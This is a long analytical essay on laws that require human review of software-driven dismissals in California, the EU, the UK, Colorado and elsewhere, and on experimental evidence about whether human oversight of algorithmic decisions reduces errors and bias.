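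A lawyer can apparently still have a language model draft a whole brief. She must take reasonable steps to verify the output, correct its errors, keep confidential information out of systems that others can access, and tell the court that she used AI. An attorney responsible for the filing must also personally verify every citation. These are mostly duties to check the work, and the courts will have to decide when a lawyer's use of AI stops being assistance and becomes delegation.

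The rule for arbitrators, the private judges who settle many employment disputes, is stricter. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. But the definition of generative AI covers only systems that can generate content such as text or images. An arbitrator therefore might not break the rule by relying on a statistical score of a claim's strength, though asking a chatbot to weigh the evidence would break it.

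SB 574 passed its final votes 75–0 and 39–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) refers to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on faulty AI output. The restrictions on attorneys start in 2027, according to Maxwell's *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (2026).

Reserving decisions for people suits medicine and law because the state already licenses members of these professions and can discipline them. Warehouse managers are not licensed, so a law that reserved decisions about dismissal for them would need some other way to make them take the task seriously.

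### What SB 947 requires before a dismissal

Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its main provision requires a human to corroborate any disciplinary decision or dismissal that rests "primarily" on software.

The reviewer can use other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) tells employers that a manager "will need to review" these materials. That is prudent, but the law requires less, because the list only gives examples and the reviewer may instead use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output".

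This alternative is the law's main weakness. Suppose a picker handles 95 items an hour, but her broken scanner records 84. Version B gives her a high dismissal score, partly because of that figure. Her manager opens the same record, sees 84, and concludes that the score is right. The picker's lawyer could argue that corroborating something means confirming it with separate evidence. The employer would reply that the legislature expressly allowed the tool's own data and removed a requirement for an "independent investigation" from an earlier draft.

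SB 947 also doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, authority or minimum amount of time for the review. Colorado's law and California's privacy regulations require the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision.

If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it to make the decision. Most Californian employees work at will, so the company could still dismiss the picker for another lawful reason. But if it did so the next morning, it would struggle to show that the score played no part.

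When an employer relies primarily on the tool, it must give the worker a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice has to be in plain language, and in the language the employer normally uses with its staff. It must tell her:

- that the employer relied primarily on an automated system
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- whom to contact for more information, including about her right to a description of her own data
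- that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights

The notice needn't include the score, the reasons or the vendor's name. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used, but SB 947 sets no deadline for providing it.

The Labor Commissioner (a state official) and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager's time costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20. The penalty alone therefore makes reviews worthwhile only if the employer would otherwise expect to pay it in more than one case in 25. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which strengthens the incentive to review. The Commissioner can order temporary relief while investigating, which might keep a worker in her job.

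SB 947 does help with proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Otherwise the worker would have to prove what her manager was thinking. However, the first half of this provision refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissals. This looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, because the same sentence later mentions termination. A court would probably read the provision as covering dismissals, but an employer has an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

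A union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic management. The law also exempts some aircraft and defence work if federal law or a federal contract requires the system.

### How California's duty shrank

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both SB 947 and its predecessor, SB 7. An early version of SB 7 would have barred employers from relying primarily on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and would have let workers appeal, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version that passed in September 2025 mainly required notice. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025) said employers would have to give detailed advance notice of AI used in employment decisions, and another notice after a dismissal that relied primarily on it. The California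 Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) records votes of 27–10 in the Senate and 45–17 in the Assembly.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He agreed that automated systems can harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed the bill's ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good work.

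Senator Jerry McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which left out the advance notice. The trigger was still broad at first, and a legislative analysis of the 26 March version describes a duty to investigate whenever an employer used an output "to assist" in a decision. Amendments then cut parts of the bill at almost every stage.

| | 26 March | 4 June | 16 June | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
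| When a person must check | Output used "to assist" | Employer "primarily relies" on it | Same | Same |
| What the person must do | Investigate independently | Same | Same | Corroborate, possibly with the tool's own data |
| What data the worker can get | A copy covering 12 months | Same | Same | A description |
| Can the worker sue under the bill? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on using customer ratings | Yes | Yes | No | No |

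In late amendments, legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed account deactivations from the bill's main duties. The June text had expressly covered independent contractors. Drivers like those in the Dutch case against Uber will therefore probably gain nothing from SB 947 if California law treats them as contractors. Uber and Lyft registered opposition to the bill, but nothing on the record shows that they secured this change.

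The June versions also banned software that predicts a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions" for use in employment decisions. That ban might have outlawed Version B altogether, depending on whether identifying a resemblance to dismissed workers counts as predicting behaviour. The final text bans only narrower practices, such as inferring a worker's race or disability, or predicting that she will exercise her legal rights and punishing her for it.

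A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly's privacy committee that SB 947 would raise costs, expose even the smallest employers to litigation, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. It said it shared the concern about workers dismissed solely by software, but that the bill was "not tailored to those scenarios". The coalition also complained that SB 947 had undone amendments to SB 7. This was a fair complaint about the trigger, at least at first, because the final version of SB 7 used a "primarily relies" test for notices after a dismissal, while the first version of SB 947 used "assist".

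The unions cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those (about 12% of all managers surveyed) let it decide without any human input. A careers website's poll is weak evidence for a statute, and the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment gave a better example. A software developer in California was dismissed by his employer's system because of an error in its data. The system cut off his access to the office and his workstation, and he missed three weeks of work without pay before the company resolved the problem. Even a weak duty to corroborate would probably have prevented his dismissal.

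The labour committee also warned in its analysis that enforcement could cost the state millions of dollars a year, and that lawsuits would add to the courts' workload. Removing workers' right to sue reduced that added workload and addressed much of the employers' complaint about litigation. The Chamber still opposed the final bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

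The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) announced the result and described a duty of human oversight whenever employers use a system "to assist" in dismissals, but the bill no longer contained that duty.

The loss of the independent investigation probably matters more than the change from "assist" to "primarily relies", because it weakens the check for every worker the law still covers. The wording change, which got the most attention, exempts employers who give a score real but secondary weight.

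### Review on request under the GDPR and UK law

Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a company makes a solely automated decision about a person because it is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consented. The company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorised the decision, that statute must provide its own safeguards. The company normally has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the case is complex.

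Article 22(3) doesn't specify who should carry out the review. The European regulators' 2018 guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and considers all the relevant data and anything the affected person adds. The picker's input is important because she may be the only one who knows that her scanner was broken.

Article 22(3) should rarely apply to dismissals. An employer can hardly claim that automation is necessary when a manager could make the decision, and employees are seldom free to refuse consent. So an EU employer that dismisses someone by software alone has usually broken the prohibition in Article 22(1), even if it offers a review afterwards.

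The UK has removed that prohibition for most decisions, so people depend more on the review for protection. Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives them much the same rights as Article 22(3), plus information about the decision. It sets no qualifications for the reviewer and no deadline of its own, although the general one-month limit for data protection requests appears to apply. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

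The UK kept a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership. Such decisions generally need explicit consent or a specific legal justification. If Version B counts absences and its records show which ones were due to illness, the company may not be able to automate the dismissal at all.

Review on request takes much less time than checking every case. If 200 pickers lose their jobs and 20 object, a manager who spends 20 minutes on each objection needs less than seven hours, compared with 67 hours to review everyone in advance. But if ten of the 200 dismissals were mistaken and only five of those workers object, even a perfect reviewer would leave five mistakes in place. Part of the time saved comes from workers who had a good case but didn't object because they didn't know it or were busy looking for another job.

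### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI act relied more on prevention. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. It also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review "if technically feasible". Governor Jared Polis signed it but published his reservations about the burden on companies. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to the end of June 2026, after negotiators failed to agree on how developers and the businesses using their systems should share liability.

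Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It gives businesses much of what they wanted. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it drops the duties of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* describes a shift from preventing discrimination to notice and disclosure. Consumers kept a right to human review and gained the broad "materially influence" trigger.

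According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an employer must tell people that it uses this technology. If the result goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to give that person a plain-language description of the technology's role. The person can then ask for the personal data used, correct factual errors and request meaningful human review.

The employer owes this review only if it is commercially reasonable, as Lowenstein Sandler notes. The 2024 wording gave employers little room to refuse, because the test was technical feasibility and a person can nearly always read a file. Under the new wording, a company can argue that 200 reviews would cost too much, and its argument gets stronger the more people it dismisses.

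Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company has 60 days to fix it. A worker whose employer ignored her request for a review might therefore get it two months late, and she can't sue under the act to speed it up.

Under the 2024 act, the company was supposed to check whether Version B treated night-shift or disabled workers unfairly. Under SB 26-189, ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a worker who lost her job because of the score may be the first person to examine it closely.

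When Polis signed SB 26-189, a federal lawsuit and the attorney general's rulemaking were both unresolved. Lawyers warned that the lawsuit, brought by the AI company x.AI, could delay the law's start. By July, National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) listed a federal lawsuit, presumably the same one, among the events that came before the replacement, and advised companies to prepare for 1 January 2027, which is still the start date. The attorney general must adopt rules by that date clarifying what companies have to disclose after an adverse outcome, so employers may have to design their notices before they have had much time to study the rules.

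### Platform workers, Canada and South Korea

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a person to make certain decisions and lets workers request a review afterwards. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also protect its reviewers from punishment for overriding the software.

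The directive is stronger than SB 947 in almost every respect, and it protects the drivers SB 947 probably leaves out. It does not protect a picker who is an ordinary warehouse employee, even if the same software manages both the picker and the drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The rights to a later review differ mainly in who can use them and how easily a company can avoid them.

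| Law | Who can ask | Who reviews | Time limit | When there is no right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | People subject to a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Someone with authority to change it, according to regulators | One month, or three in complex cases | A statute authorised the decision and has other safeguards |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not specified | Apparently the same | A person was meaningfully involved |
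| Colorado SB 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome that technology materially influenced | A trained person with authority to override | 30 days for the description of the technology's role | Review isn't commercially reasonable |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed | The platform | Two weeks | The work isn't done through a platform |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, bases the human role in a system on the likely impact of its decisions. The directive binds federal departments but not private companies. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The system can decide alone at Levels I and II, where effects are minor or likely to be reversible, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where effects are serious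 and hard to reverse.

This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but the department scores its own system. Level III starts just above 50%, and a department with strong enough safeguards can deduct 15% from its raw score. With that deduction, a system that scores 58% would fall to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The safeguards may justify that, or they may consist of documents and consultations that don't help someone whose file contains a mistake. If a department used Version B on its own staff, the level should be high because losing a job is hard to reverse.

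South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the form of oversight more open. Operators of "high-impact" AI must have people manage and supervise it, must explain its results as far as technically feasible, and must keep records. High-impact uses include evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening, and probably dismissal. The act does not give a worker the right to have someone reconsider her case. She would have to rely on the country's data protection law, which since 2024 has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse it or have a person process it again.

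### One dismissal in California and the UK

Suppose that in September 2027 the warehouse company dismisses the picker with the broken scanner. Version B gave her a score of 0.83, and a manager approved the dismissal in 18 seconds.

In California, her case would go roughly as follows.

1. **Before the dismissal**, the company needs someone to corroborate the score, because it relied primarily on Version B. It will claim that the manager did this by glancing at her recorded speed of 84 items an hour.
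2. **On the day**, she should get the separate notice with her dismissal letter. It tells her about the software and the human check, but not why she scored badly.
3. **She asks for a description of her data** and learns about the 84. She knows the figure is wrong, but nothing in SB 947 requires the company to listen to her.
4. **She turns to the privacy regulations.** An 18-second approval probably means that the tool substantially replaced the manager's judgement. If the company is large enough for these regulations to apply, it should have let her opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who could overturn it. An appeal is her best chance to explain about the scanner.
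5. **She complains to the Labor Commissioner.** If she can show that the company used Version B, the company has to justify what it did. She can't bring her own lawsuit under SB 947.

All this becomes harder if the company decides that it did not rely "primarily" on the score. It would then send no notice under SB 947, and she might not know that Version B exists. She would have learned about it from the advance notice in SB 7, which Newsom vetoed. He did not consider this drawback in his veto message.

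In the UK, ordinary employment law comes first.

1. **Before the dismissal**, the company should investigate, hold a meeting with her and offer an appeal, under a code of practice from Acas, the public body for workplace disputes. She could mention the scanner at the meeting. If the company skips these steps and she later wins a claim for unfair dismissal, a tribunal can increase her compensation by up to 25%.
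2. **After an 18-second approval**, the company should treat the dismissal as lacking meaningful human involvement and tell her about it. It may wrongly conclude that the manager's click was enough and tell her nothing.
3. **She makes representations and asks for human intervention.** A competent reviewer would check the scanner's fault reports and could give her the job back. Article 22C doesn't suspend the dismissal in the meantime, so she may have no wages while she waits.
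4. **If the company refuses**, she can complain to the ICO or sue for compensation under data protection law. She can also claim unfair dismissal if she has worked there long enough, but she should not wait for the company's answer, because the time limit for that claim is already running.

The result is different if the manager spends 20 minutes on the file, considers other evidence, never learns about the scanner and gives the score the most weight. In California, the person affected by the decision still gets the notice and can ask for her data, because the company relied primarily on Version B. In the UK, the manager's involvement was probably meaningful, so she loses the safeguards in Article 22C and has to rely on employment law.

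## Does human oversight improve decisions?

Human review sometimes improves automated decisions, but the experimental evidence for this is much weaker than legislators assume when they require oversight. Reviewers miss many of a system's errors and overrule some of its correct results, so they can make a good system's decisions worse. How much this matters depends on what the legislature wants the reviewer to do.

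### Three purposes

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviewed the literature on oversight and fairness and found three arguments for putting a person in charge of an AI system. A person might catch the system's errors and biases, which would protect people from discrimination. Courts can hold a person responsible for a harmful result, whereas software can't pay damages or be deterred by punishment. A person can also show empathy, for example by giving more time to an employee who misses deadlines after a death in the family.

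These purposes call for different arrangements, and a manager who approves the picker's dismissal in a few seconds serves none of them. Her broken scanner recorded 84 items an hour when she had handled 95. The warehouse company could catch that error by comparing every low speed with the scanner's fault reports, which takes hardly any judgement. To make someone responsible for the decision, it needs a named manager with the time and power to refuse a dismissal. To give her a human answer, it needs someone to listen to her.

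Most of the evidence on human oversight concerns whether it catches errors. People may also value being heard, even if it rarely changes the outcome, and that can be a reason for oversight even where it does little for accuracy. But this reason supports having a reviewer meet the affected worker more than having one sign off a list of decisions. Reviewers may also be biased in their empathy, since people often sympathise more readily with those who resemble them.

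Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act only partly serves each of the three purposes. The vendor identifies the oversight measures without knowing each workplace, and the Act doesn't require the vendor and employer to develop them together before the system is used.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides often replace a better decision with a worse one. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government agency can point to the person overseeing the algorithm without fixing the system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame front-line staff.

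The second flaw is a bigger problem for some laws than for others. Under the UK's rules on automated decisions, the safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, so protection depends on how well that person does the job. The AI Act requires oversight in addition to duties on data, accuracy and risk management. A weak reviewer does less damage there, provided regulators enforce the other duties.

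Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with oversight by institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. If a city wanted to use Version B, the learned dismissal score, on its warehouse staff, it would have to test its managers with the tool and publish the results before the council voted.

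This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which wants the system and can run the test. But an agency that fails the test goes back to decisions by officials alone, which nobody has tested and which may be worse. The proposal is harder to apply to private employers, who have no council to ask, though a regulator or a works council could play a similar role.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

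Simple arithmetic shows why oversight can backfire. Let a system err at rate e. Reviewers correct a share c of its errors and wrongly overturn a share f of its correct results. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions, with reviewers who correct 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct results.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
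|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

Review reduces errors only if c/f, the share of errors that reviewers correct divided by the share of correct results they wrongly change, exceeds (1 − e)/e, the number of correct results per error. These reviewers have a c/f of 20, so they break even at an error rate of about 4.8%. They slightly improve a system that errs 5% of the time, which gets 19 results right for each one it gets wrong. They more than double the errors of a system that errs 1% of the time, which gets 99 right for each one wrong. As a system becomes more accurate, its reviewers have to wrongly change a much smaller share of correct results for review to help.

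The formula assumes that every decision has one right answer and that reviewers perform equally well whatever the system's error rate. The second assumption is probably optimistic, because people pay less attention when errors are rare.

Most importantly, the formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If the 10,000 decisions are all recommendations to dismiss someone and 1% are wrong, the reviewers save 40 workers from wrongful dismissal but also keep 198 whom the company had good reason to dismiss. Leaving aside managers' time, review is still worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal does more than about five times as much harm as keeping an unsuitable worker. Many people would say that it does. A legislature can therefore defend a review that increases the total number of errors, but it should say openly that it considers some errors worse than others.

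### What happens when professionals supervise a biased system

The most relevant experiment for employers comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. HR professionals earned more for hiring people who had solved many sums, and bankers for lending to people who had repaid a lot.

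About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants who had an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

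Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The table compares the average performance of the applicants participants chose with that of the applicants the AI recommended.

| Measure | Chose alone | Chose with generic AI | Generic AI's picks | Chose with fair AI | Fair AI's picks |
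|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid per 100 lent (banking) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved (HR) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Bankers who chose alone did no better than chance. Access to an AI didn't improve bankers' choices, although they could have gained more than ten units by following the generic one. The size of that missed gain is uncertain because the researchers didn't check the models on a separate set of applicants and may have overstated the models' accuracy.

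The report's findings on discrimination are partly inconsistent. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans. According to the report's summary, the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but the detailed analysis shows this reversal only among male participants. The report also contradicts itself on whether the generic AI's preference for Germans influenced Germans or Italians more.

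*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports algorithm aversion (too little reliance on a machine) rather than automation bias, which fits the 55%. But a discriminatory recommendation still shifted the outcome, so people can distrust a system in general and still be influenced by its biases. In interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

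EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and might even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. It is weaker evidence of how well a manager could do, because participants saw only the characteristics available to the AI, while a manager may know more, such as that a warehouse scanner is broken.

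### Do people follow machines selectively?

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which people followed the AI far more often. In it, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were equally well qualified, so following the AI may have seemed harmless. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had strong views about income, education and interviews, which gave them reasons to disagree with the AI.

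In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for a subtler pattern they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, who saw a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. The prediction conflicted with other evidence. They found no automation bias in any of the experiments, since participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert.

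In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The evidence that officials adhere to predictions selectively is mixed, since the experiment with civil servants did not support it.

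### People and AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed signs of a gain.

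The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This fits the error formula, since people who are good at a task are more likely to know which recommendations to reject.

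Supporters and critics of oversight can both cite this meta-analysis, because they compare the combination of human and system with different baselines. An employer that gives its managers a decent tool can expect better decisions than the managers made alone. If a legislature requires a manager to oversee an accurate automated system, it can expect worse decisions than the system would make alone, at least if it counts all errors equally. Most of the experiments measured performance on a defined task, so they provide little evidence about accountability or how workers experience the decisions.

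### Why breast screening went better

A planned division of work between people and AI did well in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned women to two kinds of screening. In one group, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. In the other, two radiologists read every image without AI.

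Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

The trial is strong evidence for using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but it does not show that radiologists improve on the AI, because no group relied on AI alone.

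Bad advice can mislead radiologists too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a September 2025 paper by the EDPS, the regulator that supervises EU institutions' use of personal data, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

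If each rating is counted as either right or wrong, the most experienced group corrected 46% of errors and made 18% of correct results wrong. By the formula, they would improve only a system that was wrong more than about 28% of the time. The Swedish trial presumably did well partly because its AI was wrong less often than that, and partly because it used the AI to decide where a second person would be most useful.

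Reviewers have also done well outside medicine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made a tool display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information besides the score, including what the caller had told them.

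| Setting | What reviewers have besides the AI's output | Does the right answer emerge later? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre experiment | Only the characteristics the AI also used | Yes, but participants got no feedback as they chose |
| Child-protection hotline | The caller's account and the family's records | Sometimes |
| Swedish breast screening | The image and years of training | Usually, through biopsies and later diagnoses |
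| Dismissals with Version B | The worker's own account, if anyone asks for it | Rarely |

The last row is discouraging for employment law because managers learn mostly from the less serious kind of error. If a manager wrongly keeps a slow picker, the company sees her results every week, but a good picker who is wrongly dismissed never gets to show that the score was mistaken.

### What makes reviewers better

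Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. The EDPS says this can reduce automation bias, and gives the example of radiology, where some clinics encourage doctors to do it. It takes longer, and a manager may stick to that first judgement even when the score is right. In the formula's terms, c probably rises, but f may rise too. If the software records both the manager's first judgement and the final decision, the employer can also count how often managers changed their minds after seeing the score, and check whether those changes improved the decisions.

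Workload limits matter because a reviewer with no time can't look for evidence that contradicts the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on machines, while having to account for one's decisions reduced it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, and advisers could override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

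Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, failed for a similar reason. Staff formally had to check the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued. Human review of dismissals at a warehouse would probably fail in much the same way if managers were rewarded for clearing the queue by a deadline.

Explanations help less reliably than legislators hope. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A plausible reason can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Version B might list "low speed" as its main factor, and a manager who reads this may stop wondering whether the speed is right. Other research has found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is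 hard and the explanation is simple, so the effect seems to depend on the design.

Training works better if it includes cases in which the system was wrong. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers such cases, and cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures reduced automation bias. The warehouse's managers will therefore learn more from practising on files with scanner faults and misrecorded absences than from being told to stay alert.

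### Why an override rate misleads

Regulators and companies often look at how frequently reviewers disagree with a system, because this figure is easy to collect. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As the EDPS says, this raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgement, but the rate alone doesn't establish whether they did.

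In the earlier example, the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the reviewers override it 390 times, a rate of 3.9%. Reviewers with the same override rate can get very different results.

| Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | 0 | 110 |
| 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 0 | 390 | 890 |

A high rejection rate is no more reassuring than a low one. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected close to half of even the strongest recommendations and gained nothing by doing so. An employer that knows a regulator watches the rate can also raise it by telling managers to reject a few names each week.

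Asking reviewers how they work isn't a good substitute for observing what they do. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much participants said they had relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Participants also rated the discriminatory AI just as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which was which.

### Testing with planted errors

Measuring oversight requires cases where the tester already knows the right answer. In airport security, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this technique mainly because it keeps people alert when real failures are rare, but it also measures how often they catch planted ones.

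The warehouse company could do the same with Version B. It would add files from another site to a manager's queue and remove them before any notice went out. Some of these files would contain a wrong speed and a fault report that reveals the error. The share of wrong scores that the manager rejects estimates c, and the share of correct scores that the manager rejects estimates f.

Measuring how often managers overturn correct results (f) takes far more files than measuring how often they catch errors. If managers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 26% and 54%, which is rough but useful. If they overturn 2% of correct results, 50 correct files will produce one such mistake on average, and the company would need about 1,000 correct files to measure the rate to within a percentage point. A company that plants only errors learns nothing about f, although whether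 review helps a good system depends on f. Planted errors must also stay rare, or managers will be more watchful during the test than they normally are.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, as in the hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier. Planted files can show whether a manager notices a broken scanner, but not whether her idea of fairness is right.

### Checklists or experiments?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets the AI Act's oversight duties. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass without its overseers ever catching an error.

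The alternative is an empirical test in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test, or whether it should do so after a software update or a change of staff.

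Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available.

A checklist that triggers a test only when its answers are unclear would miss the most worrying employer, one with perfect paperwork and managers who approve everything. For high-risk tools, it would be better to divide the testing between the vendor and employers. The vendor of Version B could run one proper experiment with real managers and publish c and f, and each employer could then check its own managers with a few dozen planted files a year. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, and agrees with Green that public evaluation and approval should come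 before deployment.

### Who takes the blame?

Oversight is also supposed to establish who is responsible, but it can do this badly even when everyone knows who the overseer was. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an overseer in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

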